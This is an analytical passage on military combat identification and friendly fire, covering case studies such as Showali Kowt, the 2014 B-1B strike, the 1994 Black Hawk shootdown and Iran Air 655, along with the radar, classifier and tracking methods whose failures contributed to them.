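It is hard to tell how many deaths blue force tracking has prevented. Official fratricide rates in Iraq and Afghanistan were low, but they do not isolate the effect of tracking from everything else that changed. Rasmussen (2007), a US Navy commander writing a thesis at a military staff college, argued that despite considerable effort since 1991 the services had yet to make the engagement of friendly forces and non-combatants less likely. This was a personal opinion, and trackers on friendly vehicles would not have helped with the non-combatants. Laboratory studies, such as the Canadian experiments that Bryant (2009) summarised in *Combat Identification (15au)*, can measure how an aid changes a shooter's judgement but not how many lives it saves in a war.

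### Markings depend on the sensor

Unlike a map, a marking attaches the identity to the object seen in the sight. In 1991 coalition crews painted an inverted V on their vehicles. Troops have also used bright panels, materials that stand out in a thermal sight, and small infrared strobe lights that are invisible to the naked eye.

Each of these markings works only for a viewer with the right sensor at the right distance. A painted V is no use to a gunner looking through a thermal sight unless the paint differs in apparent temperature from the armour around it. An enemy with night-vision goggles can also see an infrared strobe, so troops may have good reason to leave it off.

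Soldiers can also mark the enemy. During the fight for the Afghan village of Showali Kowt in December 2001, American troops pointed infrared beams at Taliban positions. The crew of an AC-130 gunship overhead saw the beams through night-vision goggles and fired on those positions. Two days later, the same soldiers suffered one of the best-known friendly-fire bombings of the war.

### The bombing at Showali Kowt, December 2001

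On the morning of 5 December an Air Force target controller with the American Special Forces was calling in strikes on Taliban fighters across a river. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, he worked out the enemy's coordinates on a satellite-navigation receiver, then changed its batteries. The receiver automatically displayed its own location after a battery change, and he did not re-enter the target. He radioed the displayed coordinates to a B-52 bomber, which dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on his own side's position. Hamid Karzai, whom Afghan factions named interim leader that day, was in a schoolhouse nearby and was cut by flying glass.

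StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002), a less authoritative source, adds that a few minutes earlier the controller had given Navy jets a target in degrees, minutes and seconds. He was converting it to decimal degrees, the Air Force's preferred form, when the battery ran low. If this is right, the battery change interrupted a conversion he had to do only because the two services preferred different coordinate formats.

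The bomb killed three Americans. The Pentagon first reported five Afghans dead, then six, but local fighters and Karzai's brother told the Los Angeles Times that about 25 Afghans had died. According to the first official account, the *Defense Department Report, December 5*, the bomb exploded about 100 metres from American and allied troops, but survivors said it exploded among them.

The explanation about the battery came from defence officials who spoke anonymously during the investigation, so it is weaker evidence than a published finding. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* repeats it, but describes the receiver as transmitting the aim point to the bomber, whereas in the Los Angeles Times the airman passed it by radio. The difference matters for prevention because, if the airman read the numbers out, he had a chance to notice that they gave his own position.

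On this account the receiver displayed an accurate position and had not malfunctioned, but the controller needed a different position, and both would have looked like ordinary coordinates. A blank screen after a battery change would have forced him to enter the target again. Comparing the target with the team's known position would also have caught the mistake, since the two were practically identical. The bomb's accuracy did not help, because it flew to whatever coordinates the crew gave it.

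### The B-1B strike near Arghandab, June 2014

On the evening of 9 June 2014, American and Afghan troops in Zabul Province were waiting at three pickup points for helicopters. A B-1B bomber circled above them, and its crew could see the ground through a Sniper pod, a camera system for finding and tracking targets. U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) reconstructs what followed from radio recordings, the pod's video and interviews.

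At 19:22 the controller directing the aircraft from the ground gave the crew map positions for the three groups and told them all friendly troops were within 100 metres of these points. Just before 20:00 one group came under fire in a valley. Its leader, Staff Sergeant Jason McDonald, sent five men up a nearby ridge to attack the gunmen from higher ground. One man's radio had a dead battery and another's had a broken transmit switch, so one of the five went along to relay messages. A member of the command team, more than a kilometre away, heard about the move, but neither the controller nor the ground commander received the news in any usable form.

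The bomber's crew saw muzzle flashes on the ridge, about 150 metres from the group's reported position. The controller told them that friendly troops were the only people marked with infrared strobes, so anyone else there was an enemy. When he asked whether they could see any strobes there, they replied "negative IR strobes", and he began the formal request for a strike.

At least one of the men on the ridge, Staff Sergeant Scott Studenmund, had a working strobe on his helmet, and several soldiers below had seen it. The pod could not detect it because the strobes shone at wavelengths of 0.81 to 0.91 micrometres, and the pod could detect marking devices only between 3.3 and 5.0 micrometres. Both ranges are called infrared, which may have contributed to the confusion. One pilot was also searching through night-vision goggles, which can detect such strobes only out to about 7,000 metres. The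 aircraft was more than 8,000 metres away, and the controller had refused the crew's request to fly lower because a drone was using that airspace.

The investigators called the missing strobes a false negative. A silent transponder is weak evidence of an enemy, but here the lack of a strobe was no evidence because the sensor could not detect strobes. Suppose the controller had thought the people on the ridge equally likely to be friends or enemies. If the sensor had detected 95 percent of friendly strobes, a report of no strobes would have cut the chance that they were friends to about 5 percent. Since it detected none, the report should have left that chance at 50 percent.

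The controller then made a separate mistake. His strike request put the nearest friendly troops 300 metres west of the target, but the position he had reported earlier, which was still on the pod's display, was about 140 metres south-east of the target. Six minutes later the crew asked him to confirm the 300 metres, and he did, adding that everyone had strobes on and was under fire. Neither he nor the ground commander had plotted the target against the group's last position.

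Problems with the weapons system and the radios then caused three failed passes and delayed the strike by about 20 minutes. During the delay McDonald took the strobe off his helmet, fixed it to a pack near the pickup point to mark that position as friendly, and climbed up to join the others. Millham (2014) writes in *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan 'friendly fire' incident* that McDonald took the strobe up the ridge, but the official report is more detailed on this point. Two 500-pound bombs hit the ridge at 20:21 and killed all six men, five Americans and one Afghan.

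Three minutes after the bombs landed, amid reports that they had fallen close to friendly troops, the controller asked again whether the aircraft's sensor could detect infrared strobes and was again told that it could.

### Who should have known

The investigators concluded that the strike was avoidable and blamed both the ground team and the aircrew. They judged that relying on an intermittent video feed from the pod as the only source of identification was unreasonable and did not give the "reasonable certainty" the rules required. They also doubted whether the troops were still under effective fire when the bombs fell. The phrase "effective fire" had kept up a sense of urgency that discouraged everyone from checking.

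However, the report also contains evidence that the fault went well beyond the people involved that night. All four crew members believed that the pod could see strobes, as did other Air Force aviators, other controllers and many ground units. Training courses did not specifically cover whether it could, and the relevant manuals did not address it. A crew can't easily discover such a limit, because through a pod that can't see strobes, an area with friendly forces marked by strobes looks the same as an area without them. A test against a known friendly strobe before the mission would have exposed the problem.

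Even slow position reports might have done better. The men on the ridge had moved only about 140 metres, which a soldier can walk in two minutes, so a five-minute-old icon could have shown them in the wrong place at first. But the crew saw their muzzle flashes 27 minutes before the bombs fell, so a tracker on the ridge that reported every five minutes could have shown them there several times. It would have had to work, unlike two of the group's radios, and its reports would have had to reach the controller or the bomber.

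Both services accepted some of this. An Air Force command told The Washington Times (2014) that the misunderstanding about strobes was a main reason it was considering changes to its tactics. The Washington Times (2014) reported in December that the Army had decided not to relieve the Special Forces team's leader or its sergeant.

The argument over whether people or equipment were to blame resumed after a *60 Minutes* broadcast suggested that the pod was at fault. *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018) quotes the response that the issue was "not unique to the B-1" and belonged to the pod. This defends the bomber but extends the hazard to other aircraft that carried the pod, which Military Times' *B-1B bombs killed U.S. soldiers after location mix-up* (2014) says included the F-15E, several versions of the F-16 and the A-10.

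## Recognising a target by its appearance or radar signature

Transponders, trackers and strobes need a friendly unit to carry the right equipment and keep it working. In non-cooperative recognition, a person or machine instead compares what a sensor picks up, such as an outline, a radar echo or a radio transmission, with examples collected earlier and reports the closest match. This can identify enemies as well as friends. It fails when nobody has collected the right examples, or when a friend and an enemy look alike.

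### The eye and its limits

In the First World War, air forces put national insignia on wings and fuselages partly to reduce fratricide, and German spotters used printed field guides to tell aircraft apart. Insignia and silhouettes help only when someone is close enough to see them, and by the 1960s missiles reached much further than that. American F-4 fighters in Vietnam carried the radar-guided Sparrow missile, which crews could fire at targets more than ten miles away. Harmer and Anderegg (2001) recount in *The Shootdown of Trigger 4*, an Air Force study, that crews soon found such shots often endangered other Americans more than the enemy. The crews couldn't tell whose aircraft a radar contact was, so they went back to firing at what they could see.

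By 1972 a few F-4s carried a device called Combat Tree, which interrogated the beacons that North Vietnamese MiG fighters used to show their own controllers where they were. A reply to Combat Tree identified an enemy. The crew still had to be certain that no American aircraft was ahead of them, which was hard when Navy and Air Force fighters came in from different directions on different radio frequencies. After a battle on 29 July 1972, some pilots suspected that one F-4 had shot down another. The suspected F-4 had fired two missiles at an aircraft its crew never saw. Almost 29 years later, Harmer, Anderegg and their team synchronised five cockpit tape recordings and concluded that a MiG had shot down the lost F-4.

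### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq, April 1994

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had flown past and looked at the helicopters before firing. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) later reviewed the Air Force accident board's investigation and corrected parts of it.

The United States and its allies were keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the airspace north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds. Each day, fighters were supposed to search the zone with radar before any other aircraft entered. The day's schedule gave no times for the Black Hawks, only the words "as required", so the F-15 pilots did not know that two were already there. The two helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser.

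The F-15 pilots picked up two slow contacts on radar and questioned them by IFF. The helicopters' transponders could answer in three ways:

- Mode 1, a general signal with 32 possible codes. The helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone, and the F-15s were set to the code for inside it. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had ever corrected them.
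- Mode 2, which identifies a particular aircraft. The helicopters were sending the correct code.
- Mode 4, the encrypted format. The lead pilot said on the day that his first question had drawn a positive Mode 4 reply. Nine days later he told the board that it had lasted only a second, and he put it down to an anomaly in the equipment.

The board's president blamed the Mode 1 mismatch for the lack of a Mode 1 reply. GAO rejected this explanation because an Air Force task force had found that, on two of the lead pilot's four attempts, his equipment should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. Tests a few days after the shootdown found nothing wrong with his set, though his wingman's could not display Mode 4 replies from the test equipment. One helicopter's transponder had burned, and the other had been switched on. Nobody has established why the F-15s received so little.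 The one-second reply should have counted for more than the silences, because a friendly aircraft can fail to reply for many reasons, while an Iraqi helicopter had no key to produce a valid Mode 4 reply.

An AWACS radar aircraft was watching from Turkish airspace. Its crew knew that the Black Hawks had taken off from the town of Zakhu and were flying east into the zone. The aircraft was receiving the helicopters' Mode 1 and Mode 2 replies, while the F-15s received nothing. The replies were intermittent from about seven minutes before the shootdown, then continuous for two minutes, until the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the consoles to tell apart. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but the AWACS crew never told them about the Black Hawks. The helicopter crews were on another radio frequency and heard none of these exchanges. According to New World Encyclopedia's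 *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the AWACS crew had earlier tagged the helicopters as friendly but suspended the symbols when the helicopters landed.

The rules then required a visual identification. Each F-15 made one pass. The lead pilot saw the helicopters for three to four seconds, and the wingman, from further away, for two to three. The board concluded that at such speeds, heights and distances the pilots were unlikely to have seen the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot took the helicopters for Hinds, Soviet-made attack helicopters that Iraq flew. A Hind carries weapons on stub wings, and these Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted in a similar place. He told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour, and had assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. He acknowledged that they could have been Syrian or Iranian.

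Such a look can add little to what pilots already believe. As an invented example, suppose the pilots knew of no friendly flights and put the odds that the helicopters were Iraqi at 19 to 1. Suppose also that a three-second look gives the impression of a Hind 90 percent of the time when the helicopter is a Hind, and 60 percent of the time when it is a Black Hawk with fuel tanks. That impression multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the pilots' confidence from 95 percent to about 97 percent. Nearly all of that confidence came from the flight schedule. If the AWACS crew had told them about the Black Hawks, so that the odds began at 19 to 1 the other way, the same look would have left the chance of a Hind at about 7 percent.

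The wingman was supposed to check the identification independently. When the lead pilot asked him to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds, he answered "Tally two". The board thought that the lead pilot could reasonably take this as confirmation, but the wingman maintained that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The officer who investigated the charges against the wingman thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the answer came. Each pilot then fired one missile. The wingman told GAO that they should have taken another pass.

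They had time for one, because the helicopters were flying south-east and threatened nobody. The officer directing the mission from the ground said that the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone. The task force's commander suspected that rivalry played a part, because two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later and F-16 pilots had scored the operation's only previous kill by a fighter.

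An Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes. Until then the operation had flown over 50,000 hours without a major accident, and several safeguards had weakened unnoticed, including the helicopters' use of the right code. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer and scholar of organisations, called this practical drift, in which local habits slowly move away from written procedure while nothing goes wrong. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, used the case to try out a method that explains accidents by inadequate safety controls at each level of an organisation. Both approaches help explain why the pilots expected to find only Iraqis, but a better look might still have corrected that expectation.

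Commanders responded partly by improving recognition. They had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades, and the Air Force replaced its training slides and videos with computer programs that showed aircraft from many angles. Most of the other immediate changes made identification less dependent on sight: radios on which helicopters could talk to fighters, flight times in the schedule, and a spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode 4 worked before it entered the zone. Being close enough to see an aircraft still does not guarantee that a pilot will recognise it. Unconfirmed videos described in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* indicate that the Kuwaiti fighter that shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 was within visual range.

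### What an engine does to a radar echo

Flying close enough to identify an aircraft by eye takes time and exposes the pilot to danger, and a missile crew on the ground cannot do it. Perhaps the simplest alternative is to listen for the aircraft's radar. Each type of radar transmits at its own frequencies, with its own pulse shapes and repetition rates, so a receiver can identify the radar by comparing an intercepted signal with a library, which narrows down the aircraft carrying it. The method does not work on an aircraft that transmits nothing.

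An aircraft can withhold a reply to a friend-or-foe system, but it is harder to withhold a radar echo. Early radar operators noticed that propellers altered the echo in a characteristic way, and jet engines do the same. Jet intakes reflect radar waves well, and some of the waves bounce off the spinning blades of the fan or compressor. Blades moving towards the radar slightly raise the frequency of the reflected wave and blades moving away lower it, an effect called Doppler shift. Engineers call the resulting pattern jet engine modulation.

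A computer can match an aircraft to a type of engine by separating a run of its radar echoes into frequencies. The body of the aircraft gives one strong frequency, and the rotating engine blades add weaker ones on either side. Their spacing equals the number of blades multiplied by the rotations per second, so a fan with 30 blades turning 100 times a second produces a spacing of 3,000 hertz. The computer compares this pattern with a catalogue of engines and returns the best match. A fan with 40 blades turning 75 times a second would give the same spacing, so the computer must use other features of the pattern to tell the two apart.

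The match identifies the engine but not necessarily the aircraft, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1993. Some American F-16s had one company's engine and some had another's, while the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport used the same engine. The method should at least separate fighters, which have small, fast fans, from transports, which have large, slow ones. It works only at angles where the radar beam can reach into the engine.

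### A profile along the line of sight

An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond, and a radio wave travels 300 metres in that time. Because the wave goes out and back, two surfaces return separate echoes only if they are at least half that distance, 150 metres, apart. A fighter 18 metres long therefore appears as a single blob. A pulse of three nanoseconds separates surfaces 45 centimetres apart, which divides the same fighter into about 40 slices when it is flying straight at the radar. Radars can get similar detail from longer pulses by spreading them across a wide band of frequencies.

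The result is a high-resolution range profile, a list of echo strengths from the nearest slice of the aircraft to the furthest. The nose, intakes, wing roots and tail each tend to produce a peak. A computer compares the list with stored profiles of known aircraft and returns the type whose profile fits best.

The comparison needs a very large catalogue of profiles, because an aircraft's profile from the side is very different from its profile head-on, and bombs or fuel tanks under the wings also change it. A catalogue covering 12 types of aircraft, each in three weapon loads, at every degree around the aircraft and at 40 elevation angles, would hold about 518,000 profiles. Collecting profiles of enemy aircraft takes espionage, and collecting those of allied aircraft without permission carries a diplomatic risk. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the catalogue and the matching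 method must also stay secret, because an enemy who knew which features decided the match could disguise them. This secrecy makes them hard to share with the allies who most need protection.

Some aircraft also look alike from certain directions. A trade journal that the Office quoted found that the Soviet Su-27 resembled the American F-14 from ahead or behind, and that its forward part resembled the F-16 from some angles if the observer did not know the range. The journal was comparing how the aircraft look to the human eye, but the same shapes also reflect radar waves.

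### Learned classifiers

Radar can also make pictures. A synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a stretch of an aircraft's or satellite's path, so that a small antenna gives an image as sharp as a very long one would, at night and through cloud. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the usual way of finding targets in these images to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed in 1993:

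1. Pre-screening: a fast program goes through the whole scene, discards obvious background and keeps small regions that may contain a target.
2. Discrimination: a slower program examines those regions and throws out false alarms, such as bright rocks or buildings.
3. Classification: a third program assigns each remaining region to a type, and sometimes to a particular model.

Engineers used to choose by hand the features that the classification step compared, such as the outline or the positions of the brightest reflections. Most recent classifiers learn them. Engineers feed a neural network thousands of labelled images and adjust its internal weights until the correct label usually gets the highest score. Afterwards the network needs no catalogue, because whatever it has retained from the examples is in the weights. A new image goes in, and out comes a score for each type on the list. (Patriot's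 computer in 2003 instead applied rules that engineers had written.)

The network usually turns scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. For each type, it raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the score, then divides by the total for all the types. The percentages always add up to 100, so a network trained on three types splits the full 100% among those three, whatever is in the image. The classifier in the invented example below has never been trained on farm tractors.

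| Listed type | Score for a real tank | Percentage | Score for a farm tractor | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 6 | 93.6% | −5 | 93.6% |
| Troop carrier | 3 | 4.7% | −8 | 4.7% |
| Truck | 2 | 1.7% | −9 | 1.7% |

The tractor matches nothing on the list, so its scores are low. But softmax converts scores to percentages using only the differences between them, which are the same in both cases, so the operator sees "tank, 93.6 percent" both times. Adding an "other" category to the list helps with objects that resemble its training examples, but someone has to think of those examples in advance.

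### Letting the machine answer "unknown"

Open-set recognition aims to build classifiers that sort known types correctly and reject objects of any other type. The simplest method rejects any object whose highest percentage falls below a threshold. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, explains that this method assumes unknown objects will get low percentages. The assumption often fails, as with the tractor, and an adversary can also design images that produce high percentages.

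Better methods measure how far an object is from the known examples before softmax discards that information. One of them, OpenMax, uses activations in the network's second-to-last layer and extreme-value statistics to estimate the probability that an object belongs to none of the listed types.

A simpler version appears in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which describes a way to recognise drones by their radio signals. The network turns each signal into a point in an abstract space, where signals from one type of drone form a cluster. The computer measures a new signal's distance from the centre of each cluster, allowing for how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. It then compares the distance to the nearest cluster with a limit, which is the average distance of that cluster's members from its centre plus three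 standard deviations. If members lie 2 units from the centre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 3.5. A signal 3 units away gets the type's name, and one 5 units away is labelled "unknown" and goes into a pool where the computer looks for new types.

This limit is set using only known drones, so it controls how many of them the system wrongly rejects, roughly one in a thousand if the distances follow a bell curve. It does not control how many unknown drones the system accepts, because that depends on how close their signals fall to a known cluster.

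Unknown objects are hard to reject when they resemble a listed type so closely that a classifier accepts them with high confidence. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) address this problem in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. Their method checks whether there is enough evidence for the particular type the classifier has picked, instead of applying one general cut-off. In tests on photographs of birds, aircraft and everyday objects, it substantially reduced these confident errors while rejecting the same share of known objects. The military equivalent would be an ally's modified version of an aircraft that the enemy also flies. This case is likely to occur, and a mistake would have serious consequences.

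A rejection limit tuned on one piece of equipment may also fail on another. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) examines how to recognise individual transmitters by tiny quirks in their signals. Each receiver adds its own quirks, which shift both the boundaries between known transmitters and the confidence values used for rejection. Researchers have tested most rejection methods on the same receiver that supplied the training data, or on a very similar one. An armed force that tuned a limit on one radar and used that limit on hundreds of others would face the same problem.

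### Tests in 2025 and 2026

MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, has been the standard test of radar image classifiers for decades. The US military collected the images in the 1990s. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a classifier trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Harder versions use test images taken at 30 and 45 degrees. Modern networks classify nearly 99 percent of the images in the basic test correctly.

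In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this score is a poor guide to performance in the field. Most of the public MSTAR images show vehicles at the same grassy location, in the middle of the frame. The background can correlate with the type of vehicle, so a network can raise its score by recognising the grass. They spent nearly two years building a larger dataset with a radar on a drone.

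| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 14,557 | 194,324 |
| Vehicles | 10 military types | 40 civilian types |
| Scenes | Grass | City, factory, sandstone, woodland, bare soil |
| Position in the image | Centred | Randomly offset |
| Downward angles | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |

Liu and colleagues put 15 representative methods through seven kinds of test. Methods that had done well on earlier data performed poorly when the viewing angle or the scene changed between training and testing. A foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images before it learned this task, did best. The team has an interest in showing that the older test, MSTAR, is too easy. Zhou and colleagues also call real-world deployment difficult, but the two teams share several researchers. However, *SAR-GTR* (2025), which describes a different classifier, also treats MSTAR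 as too small and idealised to separate current methods, and the new set as more demanding.

Even the new set reflects easier conditions than a battlefield. The drone flew mostly at night in light wind and no rain, and the team kept the vehicles a set distance apart. Only 11 of the 40 types appear in woodland or on bare soil, and those two scenes supply less than 9 percent of the images. Aircraft are even harder to recognise than vehicles or ships, according to Liu and colleagues, because their smooth surfaces give less distinctive echoes.

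*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) presents a network that recognises 12 types of aircraft from simulated range profiles while an enemy jams the radar. It identified about 80 percent of the aircraft correctly when noise was ten times as strong as the signal, and more than 90 percent once noise fell below about three times the signal. These are good results for so much noise, but simulated aircraft match the catalogue more closely than real ones would, and the figures do not cover a change of radar or an unfamiliar weapon load.

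The same network, with OpenMax added, accepted 99.75 percent of known aircraft. Its open-set score was 90.53 percent, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen unknown aircraft as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one. This score averages over every possible familiarity limit, so it can overstate performance at the limit actually used. If the familiarity scores of known and unknown aircraft followed bell curves of equal width, a limit that accepted 99.75 percent of known aircraft would reject only about one in six unknown ones. Real scores may give a better result, but a high average does not rule out one this poor.

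How far a shooter can trust a classifier's alarms also depends on the base rate, the share of vehicles in the area that are real targets. Suppose a district holds 2,000 civilian trucks and 10 enemy tanks. A classifier that correctly identifies 99 percent of each will report about 10 real tanks and 20 trucks as tanks, so two-thirds of its alarms will be false. If a new viewing angle cuts its accuracy to 90 percent, it will report nine real tanks and 200 trucks as tanks, and 96 percent of its alarms will be false.

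The Office of Technology Assessment considered a device with 90 percent reliability adequate as a last check on top of existing procedures but disastrous as a replacement for them. If a crew's normal procedures would lead it to fire on one friend in 1,000, a further check that catches 90 percent of those mistakes would reduce the figure to one in 10,000. Used alone, the same device would misjudge one friend in ten, which matters for any weapon that fires on a classifier's output. The one in 10,000 figure holds only if the check's mistakes are independent of those made in the earlier procedures. The visual pass over Iraq in 1994 was a last check, but it was not independent, because the pilots already expected to see Iraqi helicopters.

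## How an identity is attached to a radar track and lost

A transponder's reply or a classifier's best match describes an object at one moment, but the object keeps moving, and a missile crew may not decide to fire until minutes later. In the meantime, a computer attaches the identity to the object's track. A tracking fault can therefore put an enemy's label on a friend, or leave a friend with no label, even when the original identification was correct.

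### Building a track

A rotating search radar detects an aircraft once per turn and measures its distance and bearing. Radars that steer their beams electronically can do this more often, but the computer's task is the same. Suppose a radar turns once every 4 seconds and is following an aircraft 100 kilometres away that is flying straight outwards at 250 metres a second.

1. Predict: in 4 seconds the aircraft should cover 1 kilometre, so the computer expects it at 101 kilometres.
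2. Search: the computer opens a window around the expected position and ignores detections outside it.
3. Match: one detection lies inside the window, at 101.3 kilometres, and the computer treats it as the same aircraft. If there are several, the simplest rule takes the nearest. Better programs keep more than one pairing open until later detections settle the question.
4. Update: the prediction and the detection both contain errors, so the computer takes a position between them. If it moves halfway across the 300-metre gap, it puts the aircraft at 101.15 kilometres. It corrects the speed too. A gap of 300 metres in 4 seconds suggests an extra 75 metres a second, and adding a fifth of that raises the estimate to 265.

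Engineers choose how far each detection moves a track's estimated position. With larger corrections, the track follows a turning aircraft sooner but also jumps with every measurement error. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which recalculates the size of the correction at each step from the expected errors in the prediction and the detection.

The size of the window is a compromise as well. A fighter turning at three times the force of gravity moves about 240 metres off its predicted straight line in 4 seconds, and about 1.5 kilometres in 10. A small window will lose it, but a large one may include a neighbouring aircraft. When two aircraft fly close together or cross, the computer can match each one's detections to the other's track. The tracks still look normal, but each label is following the wrong aircraft.

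Trackers also need rules for starting and deleting tracks. A program might start a track after three detections in five turns of the radar, and delete it after several turns without one. If the aircraft then reappears, the computer gives it a new track with a new number. The new track doesn't have the old identity unless the software or an operator transfers it.

### Attaching a reply to the right track

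An IFF interrogator calculates a transponder's distance from the time the reply takes to arrive, and its bearing from the direction of the interrogator's antenna. The computer then looks for a radar track near that position. Distance is usually more accurate than bearing, because the same bearing error produces a larger sideways error the further away the aircraft is.

| Distance to the aircraft | Sideways error from half a degree | Sideways error from one degree |
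|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 0.17 km | 0.35 km |
| 50 km | 0.44 km | 0.87 km |
| 100 km | 0.87 km | 1.7 km |
| 200 km | 1.7 km | 3.5 km |

Suppose two aircraft are flying side by side, 1 kilometre apart and 100 kilometres from the interrogator, and only one of them replies. If the bearing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree, and the computer assigns the reply to the track closest to the measured bearing, it will choose the wrong aircraft about 28 percent of the time. Averaging three replies cuts this to about 16 percent if the errors are independent. If the antenna points half a degree off, every bearing is shifted in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

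An interrogator can also remove a lot of clutter by rejecting replies from outside a chosen band of distances, called a range gate. The gate must follow the aircraft, and on some equipment the operator has to move it by hand.

### Matching tracks from several sensors

A ship may receive tracks of the same aircraft from its own radar, from another ship and from a radar plane. To compare them, its computer has to convert them to the same coordinates and the same time, which requires each radar's exact location, the direction each radar treats as north, and clocks that agree. If two clocks differ by 2 seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second will appear in two positions half a kilometre apart. Engineers call the correction of constant errors in location, north and time registration, and they often do it by comparing measurements of an object that both sensors can see.

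The computer then checks whether the remaining difference is small enough to be measurement error. If one radar is typically wrong by 300 metres and another by 400, the combined error is 500 metres (the square root of 300² + 400²). Two tracks a kilometre apart differ by twice that, so a program that allows up to three times the combined error would merge them. If one radar also has an uncorrected bearing error of half a degree, at 200 kilometres that error pushes the tracks another 1.7 kilometres apart. The difference is then more than five times the typical error, and the screen shows two aircraft where there is one. A looser limit would merge the tracks, but it would also merge those of aircraft that really are separate.

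| Fault | What happens | What happens to the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate track | One aircraft has two tracks | One may be marked friendly while the other stays unknown |
| False merge | Two aircraft share a track | One label covers both |
| Swap | Two tracks exchange aircraft | Each label follows the wrong aircraft |
| Dropped track | The computer deletes the track after missed detections | The replacement starts without an identity |
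| Stale track | The symbol remains but new data have stopped | The label marks a place the aircraft has left |

A computer can also build a track with no object behind it at all, as Patriot computers did with false missile tracks in 2003.

Ships that share tracks must also agree on a number for each one. Each ship's computer numbers what it detects, so when two ships find they are following the same aircraft, one of the numbers must be dropped. The computers can drop it at once, but a sailor talking over an internal voice circuit may still be using it.

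### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf. During the fight, Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the plane. Two missiles destroyed it and killed all 290 people aboard.

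Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the data tapes from the ship's Aegis system, and these contradicted what several of the crew remembered seeing.

The airliner's transponder was working and answered in Mode 3, which airliners and military aircraft share. Soon after take-off, a sailor questioning the contact from a separate console saw a reply in Mode 2, a military format, with the code 1100. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used that code, and he announced an F-14. The airliner was not transmitting in Mode 2. The sailor had set his range gate over Bandar Abbas, and it did not move with the aircraft. The airliner later closed on the ship at 5 or 6 miles a minute, so a gate left over the airfield would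 soon have been miles behind it. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, and the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, but investigators never confirmed its source.

The Mode 2 reply appeared once, possibly twice, in the first minutes and never again. The ship's main radar system showed only Mode 3 throughout. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat, disputed the F-14 label, and it stayed on the track until the end.

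The track's number also changed. Vincennes at first called the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, which was sharing tracks with it over a data link, called it 4131. The computers identified the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131. In some later reconstructions, the system then reassigned 4474 to a distant American aircraft that was descending, and when Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending. This would explain the mistaken report that the airliner was diving at the ship.

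The evidence fits that explanation only in part. Until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the crew passed Rogers the correct altitude. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer following the contact, then began to report that it was descending by 1,000 feet per mile. He had estimated its height at about 11,000 feet, so if his reports had been right, it would have been between 5,000 and 8,000 feet by 9 miles. It was above 13,000 feet and climbing. He testified that he gave these reports at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9, which matched the airliner's actual distances. If he had simply been reading the wrong track, the distances should have been wrong too. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not tell whether they had concluded this independently.

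Two Navy medical specialists proposed another cause, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and under extreme stress his mind may have rejected data that did not fit. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on interviews after the event, and nobody could test it.

His own console showed the aircraft climbing, and so did the one in front of the senior air-defence officer beside Rogers. That officer passed the reports on without looking at his console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who made the reports. The four large screens that Rogers used showed the aircraft's position and heading but could not display live altitude, so he could not tell from them whether it was climbing or descending.

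#### Whether the errors decided the outcome

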